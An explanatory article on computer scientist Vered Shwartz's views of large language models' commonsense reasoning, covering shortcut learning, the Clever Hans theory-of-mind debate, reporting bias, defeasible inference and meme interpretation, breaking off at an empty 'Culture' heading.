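# Vered Shwartz on what large language models do and do not understand

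## Who Vered Shwartz is and what she means by understanding

Vered Shwartz is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. She works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds programs to translate, interpret and produce human language. Most of her research is on commonsense reasoning, the everyday conclusions that people draw from knowledge they share and seldom state. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, she has often commented in the press on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Developers train an LLM to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions.

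Shwartz's view of large language models is mixed. In *Reality Check* (2023), the abstract of a talk, she said they had contributed to "a major breakthrough" in understanding people's questions and commands and in producing fluent text. She accepts that they hold a good deal of factual knowledge. In UBC Science's *ChatGPT has read almost the whole internet* (2024), an interview, she said that current models "have displayed some form of common-sense reasoning". But she regards that reasoning as patchy and does not think it amounts to human understanding. She is bluntest in the introduction to *Lost in Automatic Translation*, her 2025 book for general readers, where she writes that the technology "doesn't really 'understand' language the way humans do" and is "certainly not sentient". Her view had changed little by March 2026, when she told Cortes Currents, a Canadian community news site, in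 *Large Language Model AI Programs* that LLMs have "limited reasoning abilities" and cannot yet replace most human experts on most economic tasks.

### Career

According to her *Curriculum Vitae for Faculty Members* (2025), Shwartz worked as a software engineer and team leader in the Israel Defense Force from 2005 to 2011, and took all three of her computer science degrees at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. She wrote her doctoral thesis, *Learning High-Precision Lexical Inferences*, under Ido Dagan between 2015 and 2019. A lexical inference is a conclusion that depends on how two words relate. Programs that learn word meanings from text tend to place the days of the week close together, because the words appear in similar sentences. In *Natural Language Inference* (2021), the slides of a workshop talk, Shwartz used this example to show that closeness does not capture how the words are related.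 Wednesday and Thursday exclude each other, and one comes before the other.

The same slides include a passage from a 2013 textbook in which Dagan and three colleagues define the task of recognising what follows from a text in terms of human understanding. They note that any such definition assumes shared background knowledge. The passage already contains much of Shwartz's later standard for machines. An inference is good if a human reader would draw it, and human readers rely on things the text leaves out.

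From 2019 to 2021 she was a postdoctoral researcher in Seattle, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, where her research widened from relations between words to common sense. The papers listed with TWIML AI Podcast's *Common Sense Reasoning in NLP with Vered Shwartz* (2021) cover answering commonsense questions, the associations that models attach to people's first names, and conclusions that new information can weaken. She became an assistant professor at UBC on 1 September 2021, and since 2022 she has also held a research chair from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre.

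The book came out of a parallel Shwartz noticed in her own life. She was trying to teach computers English while her own English was improving, first in the United States and then in Canada, as she recalls in *AI Language Technologies are Powerful—But Not Without Limits* (2025). On her home page, she gives her fundamental goal as "building models capable of human-level understanding of natural language", so when she says that models fall short, she is judging them against a goal she is working toward herself.

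### How developers train and test a language model

An LLM is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developers give the network some text and have it predict the next word. If the prediction is wrong, they adjust the weights to make the right word more probable next time, and they repeat this across more or less the whole public internet. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about the world into the program. In UBC Science's *A common sense approach to machine learning* (2024), Shwartz stressed that this procedure does not imitate how people process or acquire language.

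A network of this kind can give a probability to any sentence, by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the book, Shwartz points out that this quantity is higher for "he eats pizza" than for "he eat pizza", a difference in grammar. It is also higher for a sentence in which it is raining and the ground is wet than for one in which it is raining and the ground is dry. She describes this as capturing "some logic".

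To write, the program produces a probable next word, adds it to the text and repeats. After next-word training, developers add a second stage, post-training. The model generates several answers to the same query, people rank them, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Many products also let the model search the web. In her interview with Cortes Currents, Shwartz traced the false statements that researchers call hallucinations to the first stage. Next-word training teaches the model the statistical regularities of human writing, so its output sounds fluent and convincing whether or not it is true.

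A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Traditionally, they collect examples, have people supply the right answers, train a model on some of the examples and test it on the rest. Newer benchmarks often come without training examples and look more like school exams. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, which Science News describes in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including anatomy, world history and law. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Concluding from that score that the model understands takes a further argument, and most of Shwartz's criticism of test scores is about that step.

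### What she calls reasoning

Shwartz gave her clearest definition in the UBC Science interview of January 2024, where she said that people reason when they "use logic and common sense to work out meaning beyond what is explicitly said". UBC Computer Science's *Introducing Dr. Vered Shwartz, Natural Language Processing researcher* (2021), a profile published when she joined the university, gives an example. Aubrey was stronger than Alex but lost to Alex at arm wrestling. Asked how Aubrey feels, almost anyone will answer "disappointed", and Shwartz lists the premises behind that answer: arm wrestling requires strength, the stronger person should therefore win, and people dislike losing. The listener has to supply and combine these premises because the sentence about Aubrey states none of them.

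She set this against her account of the models, which learn "by reading millions of documents" and by recognising patterns in them. It follows, she said, that they can only provide information about things documented on the internet, whereas humans can reason. (The remark in the same interview that people learn reasoning from birth, with its example of not running a blender at 2 a.m., belongs to her student Mehar Bhatia.)

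Taken strictly, the contrast between recognising patterns and reasoning is too sharp. "Recognising patterns" describes how a system came to be the way it is, while her definition of reasoning describes something a system does, so a program could learn only from patterns in text and still supply the missing premises about Aubrey. Her 2021 workshop slides, citing several research groups, list capturing facts not explicitly mentioned in the training text as one of the strengths of language models. Later in the interview, she said that the latest ChatGPT could tell an adult's mud pie, a dessert, from a child's.

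Her answer to a similar question that November, in UBC Language Sciences' *LangSci Meets AI Series #3* (2024), is more careful and better represents what she thinks. She said that LLMs have some commonsense knowledge from what texts state or imply, but that this knowledge is incomplete and their reasoning abilities "are limited as well". This is a claim about degree and reliability, which tests can support or undermine.

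### Four senses of "understanding"

People who argue about whether LLMs understand language often mean different things by "understand". At least four meanings are worth distinguishing: storing facts, drawing inferences, recovering what a speaker meant, and having experiences.

In her workshop slides, Shwartz uses an example to distinguish storing facts from drawing inferences. From "The office is located in Baytown" it follows that the office is in Texas. To infer this, a model needs the fact that Baytown is in Texas and the rule that anything in a city is also in the state around it, and it might have only one of the two.

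She credits models with a fair amount of factual knowledge. In a July 2021 seminar talk, whose slides the hosts posted as *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning in Natural Language* (wing.nus, 2021), she listed syntax, word meanings and factual knowledge as things models acquire from text. But she said the models of that time were imprecise. They were not very sensitive to the word "not", and when asked to name the developer of a piece of software, they gave weight to several rival companies. Her current worry about hallucination grew out of that complaint.

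Most of her claims concern inference. One of the July slides, headed "Language Generation != Reasoning" (the symbol means "is not equal to"), shows a story that a model had to continue. A girl spills orange juice on herself and cries because her clothes are wet, and her father asks why they are wet. In the continuation, she has fallen into a swimming pool because she could not see the water, and the moral is to wear a blindfold when swimming. Every sentence is good English, but the juice no longer explains the wet clothes. The example establishes that a model can write fluently without making the right inference, which is all the heading means. Because it is one hand-picked sample from a 2021 model, it cannot show how often this happened, let alone how later models behave.

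The third sense of understanding is recovering what a speaker means, and it is the one she cares about most as a researcher. She told UBC Language Sciences that much of her work aims at models that understand language "in a similar way to humans, including reading between the lines". Part of her complaint is that programs lack information. In UBC Language Sciences' *Q&A with Vered Shwartz* (2025), she said that language technologies mostly lack the context of a conversation: where it takes place, who is talking, and what they said last time. A person without that context would also make mistakes, for instance with a recipe that gives an oven temperature without the unit. So a program can fail because it lacked information or because it misinterpreted the information it had, and only the second kind of failure counts against its understanding.

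She says very little about subjective experience. The phrase "certainly not sentient" appears in brackets in the book's introduction, without an argument, and in the 2025 Q&A she mentions that chatbots behave in a "seemingly human way", for example by expressing empathy. Her experiments do not address experience either. A program might reason perfectly without feeling anything, and many creatures that feel pain would fail a reading test, so her work on common sense offers little support to either side of the debate about machine consciousness.

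These distinctions also explain why Shwartz's use of "understand" can seem inconsistent. In 2023 she wrote of a breakthrough in "understanding natural language queries", with no quotation marks of her own around "understanding", and meant that the programs respond appropriately to what people type. When she puts "understand" in quotation marks in the book, she is comparing machines with people.

She does not settle whether "the way humans do" refers to the process or to the results. If it refers to the process, current LLMs fail whatever their test scores, since by her own account they do not process language as people do. Her research suggests that she means the results, because she asks whether a model reaches the conclusions that people reach and looks at how it goes wrong. In the UBC Computer Science profile, she said that a model facing a new situation should at least give a reasonable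 answer and "make more human-like mistakes". That criterion is unusual and quite demanding, because a model could beat the average person on a benchmark and still fail it by making errors no person would make.

### Her talks from 2018 to 2026

Shwartz has spoken on this theme since at least 2018, according to the talks listed in her curriculum vitae. That year she gave a talk at a developers' congress in Vienna called "Are we there yet? Remaining Challenges in Deep Learning based Natural Language Processing". In June 2021 she gave a workshop talk about language models and common sense, titled "A bookworm barely graduating from the University of Life". In her slides for another talk that June, she credited neural networks with "impressive gains" at judging what follows from a sentence, but complained of "stupid unhuman like errors" and called the "human performance" figures on benchmarks debatable.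 Her July slides charted scores on a language-understanding benchmark, which had climbed from 71.5 to just over 90 in eighteen months, and she asked whether the problem was nearly solved. She ticked off some items but put a question mark beside whether models could generalise to situations they had not met in training. In her abstract for a 2022 talk, *Incorporating Commonsense Reasoning into NLP Models*, she identified the same problem and proposed common sense as part of the solution.

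ChatGPT changed the tone of Shwartz's talks more than their structure. She gave "Reality Check" to nine audiences in 2023 and 2024. In the abstract, she wrote that interpreting language in its non-linguistic setting, reasoning, and real-world applications remained hard despite the breakthrough, and that benchmarking needs to "drastically change". She showed the same distrust of scores in a 2023 paper with colleagues about the Clever Hans effect, which is success that comes from unintended cues. In 2024 she also gave a talk called "Debunking the Magic behind Large Language Models" at a Vancouver college.

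Her list of open problems did change, though. In July 2021 she included deductive reasoning, where the conclusion follows with certainty from the premises, among the abilities still missing. The May 2024 slides of *Reality Check* instead list reasoning "beyond deductive reasoning", such as finding the best explanation, asking what would have happened otherwise, and revising a conclusion when new information comes in. She made a similar concession on common sense. "Machines don't have that ability—yet", she said in the UBC Science profile, which the university's site dates to 2024 but her own list of media coverage dates to November 2022. By January 2024 she said models had "some form" of it.

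Her wording has hardly changed since then. She describes the models' reasoning as limited in her interview of November 2024, the book Q&A of June 2025, her essay of November 2025, and the interview of March 2026. She gives no measurement of this in any of the four. The essay also predicts no dramatic breakthroughs soon. The detailed evidence is in the research papers and technical talks, and much of it comes from models of 2018 to 2023.

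## Test scores, shortcuts and the Clever Hans argument

Shwartz distrusts high test scores because a program can find the right answers without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers call a surface pattern that makes this possible a shortcut. Her July 2021 slides, posted by wing.nus, include two examples from other groups' research. The first is a program that answers questions about photographs. When asked how many zebras a picture showed, it answered "2". The slide lists training questions about the number of dogs, zebras and giraffes, all with the answer 2, so the program could do well without counting.

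The other program predicted whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It assigned a 91.7% probability that "I didn't eat a salad" contradicted "I only had a soup but it was very filling", although a person who had only soup had no salad. Its training examples included pairs such as "The boy ran in the park" and "The boy didn't run in the park", and it had apparently learned that "didn't" signals a contradiction. Shwartz wrote on the slide, "Solving datasets but not underlying tasks!"

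The Clever Hans effect takes its name from a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to his questioners' small, unconscious movements. When the questioner did not know the answer, Hans failed. Researchers can test a program the same way, by changing a question slightly so that the suspected shortcut leads to the wrong answer. They call such a question an adversarial example.

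The programs on Shwartz's slides learned their shortcuts from practice questions that resembled the test. An LLM often gets no such practice, but its training text includes descriptions of well-known psychological tests, and it could have learned the usual pattern of a test from those descriptions.

### False-belief stories

In 2023 researchers began to argue about whether LLMs have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief stories, in which a character lacks a fact that the listener knows. In one, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who can take Sally's point of view will say she will look in the basket. In another, a container is mislabeled, and the child has to say what someone who has read only the label will think is inside.

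In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the Stanford researcher Kosinski (2023) gave models forty new stories of these two kinds. In the first version of the paper, from February 2023, he reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved them about as well as nine-year-olds do. He suggested that the ability might have emerged by itself as the models' language improved.

The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He took a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrote versions in which she had no reason to believe the label. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she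 had filled the bag and written the label herself.

In one case, GPT-3.5 favoured the right answer. Told that Sam was delighted to find the transparent bag, and asked what she loves eating, it favoured popcorn. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, but then found that a stray double space in his prompt had changed the answer to chocolate. The mistake shows that the model's answer was fragile, and also that a researcher can conclude little from one wording of one story.

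### What Shwartz and her co-authors tested

Ullman's few examples could not show how often models fail. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, which they posted as a preprint in May 2023. Shwartz is the last of the eight authors. They tested 15 models on six sets of questions about beliefs, feelings and social blunders. They built one set of 183 questions themselves, combining Kosinski's original stories with versions in which the label is correct and with alterations of the kind Ullman used.

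In the stories where someone moves an object, GPT-4, the newest model in the study, answered 97.5% of the questions about the original versions correctly. It scored 83.3% when somebody told the character about the move. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object sat on top of them in plain view. An older OpenAI model scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two alterations, although it did worse than GPT-4 on the original stories.

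The samples are small, with 73 examples across five kinds of story in the moved-object part of the set. But the researchers got similar answers when they repeated the runs, and a score of zero is hard to attribute to chance. Their figures for other questions are less consistent. On the label stories, the paper lists transparent containers among both the improvements and the declines, and it gives GPT-4's accuracy about the feelings of minor characters as 61% in one place and 74.5% in another.

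An example in the appendix is perhaps more informative than the percentages. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" the move. Nothing in the story supports this, though it is true of the standard version, in which Natalie leaves the room. ChatGPT answered the standard version correctly.

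The paper's lowest headline figure deserves less weight. On stories in which somebody commits a faux pas, GPT-4 had the best score, 27%, which is below the 30% a program would get by always giving the most common answer. But a model got credit for a story only if it answered all four questions about it correctly. On single questions, GPT-4 scored 74%, against 55% for that strategy. A model that is right 74% of the time on each of four independent questions will get all four right about 30% of the time (0.74⁴ ≈ 0.30), so GPT-4's 27% is roughly what one would expect.

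### Two shortcuts worked through

A shortcut for the label stories could be as simple as "name what is not in the container" or "repeat the label". The popcorn story shows how well each would work.

| Story | What Sam believes | "Name what is not in the container" | "Repeat the label" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn inside, label "chocolate", Sam cannot see in | Chocolate | Chocolate (right) | Chocolate (right) |
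| Popcorn inside, label "popcorn", Sam cannot see in | Popcorn | Chocolate (wrong) | Popcorn (right) |
| Popcorn inside, label "chocolate", bag transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (wrong) | Chocolate (wrong) |

Kosinski's first version contained only false-belief stories, so a program using either rule could have earned full marks on the label stories without considering Sam. A program using the first rule would fail on added stories with a correct label, and one using the second would fail on stories with transparent bags.

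A longer rule, "name the contents if the character can see them, and otherwise repeat the label", fits all three rows. But a program that follows it is already keeping track of what Sam can see, which is a good part of theory of mind, and a sufficiently good rule is no longer a shortcut. Altered questions can rule out particular shortcuts but cannot prove that none is left.

### Whether one failure rules out the ability

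Shapira and colleagues do not number their premises, but their argument needs these four:

1. Anyone with a general ability to work out beliefs can still do it when a story changes in a simple way.
2. Models pass the familiar stories and fail simple alterations of them.
3. A model that fails at least one theory-of-mind task therefore lacks the ability in general.
4. Shortcuts explain the passes better than a real but partial ability does.

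It follows that a high score on the familiar stories is weak evidence of theory of mind.

The second premise was true of GPT-4 in 2023. The third, which the paper states almost in those words, is too strong, because people fail such tasks too. Psychologists have long known that adults who know where an object really is overestimate the chance that an ignorant character will look there. Birch and Bloom published this finding in 2007, and an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses it as the human baseline. The statistics in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) imply that its human participants got only about 55% of the false-belief tasks right, yet nobody concludes that they have no theory of mind.

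Ullman has a better argument for taking failures seriously. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be over 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorised a table and never learned to multiply. Not every failure is decisive, since people also make mistakes in long multiplication. The sign of a memorised table is that the machine fails whenever the numbers are too big for the table. GPT-4's zeros look like that kind of failure. The third premise is therefore defensible if it concerns systematic failures on easy questions, provided that the failures come from a weakness in reasoning about beliefs.

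Kosinski doubted that they do, and he rebuilt his test. Each of the forty tasks now has eight versions, made up of the false-belief story, three controls in which the character knows the truth, and the same four with the objects swapped. Each version comes with two questions, and a model solves the task only by answering all 16 correctly. Someone flipping a coin would do that about once in 65,000 attempts. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. It solved 90% of the label tasks and 60% of the moved-object tasks.

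Kosinski's revision supports his critics in one respect. An older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, had solved 90% of the original tasks. Its score fell to 60% when he rewrote the stories and to 20% when he added the controls, so most of its original score was weak evidence that it grasped beliefs. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. In one of the label controls, Sam opens the bag and looks inside before she reads the label, and a program that only repeats labels would fail it. Neither of the two rules in the table can explain GPT-4's result.

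Kosinski also argued that no number of failures can prove an ability absent, just as seeing many white swans does not prove that there are no black ones. That is a good reply to the claim that LLMs have no theory of mind at all, but not to Shapira and colleagues. They grant that models have some of this ability but deny that it is robust, and a few clear failures are enough to refute a claim of robustness.

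His other objection is that GPT-3-davinci-003 may have failed the transparent-container stories because it did not grasp transparency. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) tested a version of this idea by spelling out one missing inference at a time. GPT-4 scored about 20% on the original label stories with transparent containers, and replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. Adding instead that she recognizes "what it says" produced a score of only 27%, so the rise to 90% was not simply due to the extra text.

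They concluded that GPT-4 had failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. A sceptic can reply that the successful hint nearly gives away the answer, since it describes the state of mind the model had to infer. Still, the result counts against the fourth premise, because a model that had only matched the story to a familiar template would not be expected to change its answer when given the hint. The missing step is also the kind of everyday inference that Shwartz studies, so the finding weakens the Clever Hans explanation more than it weakens her wider view of the models.

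Shapira and colleagues mention other causes that have little to do with Clever Hans. Reporting bias, the tendency of texts to leave out the obvious, may make models favor the more surprising ending. Training to be helpful may also lead a model to assume that every detail in a question matters, including a label that Sam cannot read. The assumption would be wrong for this puzzle, though it is a fairly reasonable guess about what the questioner intended.

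Part of the dispute is about words. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish giving the same answers as people from reaching them by the same mental computation. For example, a robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it sees a red dot could pass the mirror test for self-recognition, with a dot on its forehead, without recognising itself. Hu and colleagues argue that most researchers who credit models with theory of mind are judging the answers, while those who use altered stories are asking about the computation, and that both sides can be right. Shwartz's phrase about understanding language "the way humans do" is ambiguous in the same way.

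She has publicly made a more modest claim than the paper's third premise. In November 2024 she told WIRED that the models' reasoning was not "complete or robust". Models could fit that description and still have a good deal of real ability.

### Her advice on testing, and what audits found

Shapira and colleagues advise researchers to judge a model on many large datasets and to ignore impressive single conversations. They would pair each hard question with an easy one and give credit only when the model answers both correctly. Where pairing is difficult, they would score each type of question separately and judge the model by its lowest score. They also want tests built for LLMs, because psychologists validated the existing ones on people. A person who passes one theory-of-mind test will probably pass others, but nobody has shown that this holds for models. They ask companies to open up their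 training data because, they argue, outsiders can't otherwise check whether an ability emerged spontaneously or came from training on similar tests.

Most of this is sound, and Kosinski's revision illustrates well how much paired questions can reveal. But taking the lowest score has a drawback, because the more finely a researcher splits a dataset, the more likely a model will do badly on some small group of questions by chance.

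Shwartz and her colleagues also say that a model with a robust ability should succeed however it is prompted. GPT-4 scored 79% on SocialIQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations, when it simply picked an answer, but 72% when it reasoned step by step first. They ran their main tests without step-by-step prompts, warning that too much guidance could give away the structure of the task, much as Hans's owner gave away the answers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) see more value in the intermediate steps. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, they argue that final answers reveal too little about how a model reached them, and that researchers should check whether the steps are valid and whether the model relied on them.

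All of this advice guards against scores that are too high, but scores can also be too low because many benchmark questions are faulty. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, manually audited three of the six datasets in the Clever Hans paper. In SocialIQa, they found flaws such as vague wording or several equally good answers in more than 28% of the 1,954 questions they examined. With those questions removed, GPT-4's score rose from 81% to 90%. The published human score is 87%, but that is for the full set, including the flawed questions.

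On ToMi, a computer-generated set of moved-object stories, GPT-4's score rose from 70% to 85%. Some of the official answers were wrong, and in about 30% of the responses marked as errors the model had given a correct but less specific answer, such as the room when the scorers wanted the container. On the faux pas test, removing faulty stories made little difference, but GPT-4 did better when it could see the earlier questions and answers about the same story, as a human participant would. The share of stories from the original clinical test for which it got all four questions right rose from 39% to 67%.

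The Clever Hans paper therefore understated what models could do on some of its datasets. The audit did not cover the 183 questions, so it does not affect GPT-4's scores of zero on them. Mousavi and colleagues also did not conclude that the models reason well. They found that small changes in phrasing changed the scores a great deal, and they suspect that high scores partly reflect familiarity with the format.

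### Results on newer models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, does far better than GPT-4 did on standard false-belief tests. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 put the probability at about 100% for where the character believed the object was and 0% for its true location. Unlike the human adults, it showed no sign that its own knowledge influenced its estimate. GPT-4o, an older model, was inconsistent.

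Not all other recent models have reached that level. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above the human participants, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 18 points below them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 points below. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from them. On *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that requires models to make characters' beliefs explicit, GPT-5's scores range from about 73 to 96 out of 100, depending on the type of story and the aspect of the belief. These models all date from 2025, so the figures probably understate what the best models could do by late 2026.

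The Clever Hans argument is about what happens when the stories change, so success on standard stories does not answer it. Repeating the 2023 alterations would not settle it either, since newer models may have trained on them. Ullman foresaw this problem and declined to publish a systematic set of altered stories because a model could learn from it. He added in a footnote that his own paper was probably "shooting future researchers in the foot".

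The problem extends well beyond theory of mind. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to present their models. At least one company's models scored above 80% on 27 of them, and almost all of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. Deveci and Ataman could not tell how much of the rise in scores came from better reasoning and how much from test questions in the training data. They also found that the three companies adopted no new benchmarks after 2023 for reading comprehension or commonsense reasoning, which is Shwartz's field.

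## Common sense, implied meaning and missing context

Pi and colleagues traced much of GPT-4's trouble with transparent bags to a small everyday inference that the story left to the reader. According to Shwartz, such inferences are hard for a program that learns from text because people seldom write down what everybody knows.

Shwartz's July 2021 slides, posted by wing.nus, give examples of commonsense knowledge: touching a hot stove is a bad idea, dinner comes before bedtime, and commenting on people's weight is impolite.

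### Grice's maxim and reporting bias

Shwartz's explanation starts from a 1975 essay by the philosopher Paul Grice on the rules people follow in conversation. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. In her May 2024 slides, Shwartz illustrates this with the sentence "We are having coffee now". Someone at the table can see who "we" are, knows the place and time, and brings knowledge of the world and of social and cultural norms. A program that receives only those five words lacks the information about the people, place and time.

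The same habit produces reporting bias in written text. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme showed that anyone who judged how often things happen by word counts would conclude that people murder more often than they breathe.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated their experiments on neural language models, which can generalise beyond what they have read. For the first experiment, they used US statistics to work out how often people do various things in a lifetime. They compared those frequencies with word counts from a large text collection, and with the probabilities that three models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) gave to completions of phrases such as "The person is". They measured the mismatch using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The word counts scored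 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77, so all three models were further from real life than the raw text was. The models did better than the word counts on some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare events. BERT's most probable completion of "The person is" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi suspected that this was due to Wikipedia, part of BERT's training text, because so many of its entries are about dead people.

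Shwartz and Choi also had models continue short stories. After "The man turned on the faucet", one model wrote that the water started running in a steady stream, while another wrote that the man's blood sprayed everywhere. When the models had to pick the likelier of two causes or effects, the best model was right 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always giving the most common answer. They concluded that models partly overcome reporting bias, since they pick up trivial facts that texts rarely state. But the models also overestimate what is rare and newsworthy.

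Other researchers found much the same with models of that period. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), the colours that models associated with objects matched the skewed text more closely than human perception. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests reporting bias as a possible reason why models are better at distinguishing impossible events from possible ones than unlikely events from likely ones. Texts hardly ever mention impossible events but often mention unlikely ones.

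The 2020 experiment on actions has a weakness, which Shwartz and Choi partly acknowledge when they note that a model's scores are not frequencies. A program built to predict words should give "killed" a high score after "The person is", because hardly anyone writes that a person is breathing. Shwartz and Choi never asked a model which of the two happens more often, and a model might answer that correctly and still complete the phrase with "killed".

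Text can teach more common sense than Grice's maxim suggests. Speakers leave out what their own audience knows, but the web has many audiences, and people who write for tourists, children or language learners explain things that locals never mention. Writers also reveal an expectation when they report that it failed. For example, "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that such crashes usually hurt people. The models of 2020 could not make good use of this information. When Shwartz and Choi tried to use sentences of this form, the models' accuracy usually fell because they gave too little weight to negation. One model treated it as plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water.

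### The Stevie Wonder headline

Shwartz's favourite illustration of unstated knowledge is the headline "Stevie Wonder announces he'll be having kidney surgery during London concert". In her slides, she asks when the surgery is and lists three facts that a reader uses to answer.

1. Surgeons operate on kidneys under general anaesthetic.
2. People under general anaesthetic are unconscious.
3. Nobody can perform while unconscious.

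The slide's answer is that the surgery comes after the concert. That conclusion depends on two facts she leaves unstated, that the concert is Stevie Wonder's own and that he is going to perform. Given those facts, "during London concert" must describe when he makes the announcement. Otherwise the headline could mean that his operation clashes with the concert and he will have to cancel.

COMET, a program from 2019 that generates an event's likely causes, effects and circumstances, produced roughly that interpretation. Given the headline, it generated "He has to cancel the concert" as an effect. It also listed performing at the concert and going to the hospital as things he would do both beforehand and afterwards. In 2023 Shwartz, Sahithya Ravi and Raymond Ng trained a new version on about 35,000 inferences about sentences that contain several events. Its output for the headline was more sensible,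 with Stevie Wonder recovering after the surgery, although it also included the inference that he needs to have a kidney.

The headline is a good explanation of what readers do, and it is evidence about COMET. But the slides show no answer from ChatGPT, so the example doesn't show a large language model of that generation failing.

### Conclusions that new information can change

The reader's conclusion about the headline is reasonable but not certain. Philosophers and computer scientists call such a conclusion defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. For example, people presume that a bird can fly until they learn that it is a penguin. A valid deductive conclusion, by contrast, stays valid whatever one adds to the premises.

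Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, turned the idea into a test. They start with a premise P and a hypothesis H, then add an update U that is consistent with the premise. The update is a weakener if a human reader would find the hypothesis less likely after learning it, and a strengthener if the reader would find it more likely. In the notation of probability, with Pr standing for the reader's judgement:

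Weakener: Pr(H | P, U) < Pr(H | P)

Strengthener: Pr(H | P, U) > Pr(H | P)

In an example from Shwartz's slides, the premise is that a group of people are sitting around a table with laptops, and the hypothesis is that they are having a work meeting. Learning that they are in a conference room strengthens the hypothesis, while learning that they are in a library weakens it.

Rudinger and colleagues connect this to Grice, because new information can also cancel what a speaker implies. "That cake looks delicious" sounds like a request for a slice until the speaker mentions a food allergy. A program that infers implied meaning must therefore be able to retract its inferences.

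They paid people to write strengtheners and weakeners, and trained RoBERTa to tell them apart. On one of the dataset's three parts, it was right 81.6% of the time, close to people's 83.6%. But a version that saw only the update, without the premise or hypothesis, still scored 65.1%, while always choosing the more common answer would have scored about 50%. Evidently the model could get some answers from the wording of the updates alone, which is another of the shortcuts Shwartz warns about. Writing a suitable update was harder than recognising one. On the same part of the data, the largest version of GPT-2 succeeded 64% of the time, and people 83%.

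Shwartz applies the idea to a tweet with the hashtag #feminist, which claims that women who spend too much time out of the kitchen become opinionated. On the slide, she answers that the tweet seems hostile to feminism but that its author's identity could reverse this reading. When she shows the same words under the account name @FeministWoman, the author may be sarcastically mocking somebody else's sexism. The words alone don't reveal who wrote them, so a program given only the text shouldn't be confident about the author's view.

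### Memes

Images are another part of the context that text leaves out. In *MemeCap*, Hwang and Shwartz (2023) tested whether models that accept both pictures and text could explain what a person meant by posting a meme. They collected 6,384 memes from Reddit and paid people to write a sentence about the meaning of each. One meme, captioned "Her: why doesn't he understand my signals?", shows an intersection with a tree of traffic lights. A person explained that women wonder why men miss their signals when the signals are overly complicated. The model Flamingo answered that the poster was annoyed by the traffic lights.

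Hwang and Shwartz tested an open version of Flamingo, MiniGPT4, and LLaMA, which could not see the picture and worked from a written description of it. Students in the lab then judged explanations that models and people had written for 30 memes. For this comparison, all the models also received the post's title, a description of the picture and the text inside the meme. The models scored 36.6 percentage points below people on correctness, 29.3 on covering the important parts of the text, 24.5 on covering the important parts of the picture, and 18.4 on avoiding invented details. The models often copied the caption or took the picture literally.

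Thirty memes are enough to establish a gap of that size, though Hwang and Shwartz acknowledge that the judging was partly subjective. The models are now obsolete, and even in 2023 they were small substitutes for GPT-4, whose public API did not yet accept images. The study is still useful for its account of what reading a meme involves, but its scores don't measure how well the models of 2026 do it.

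### Culture

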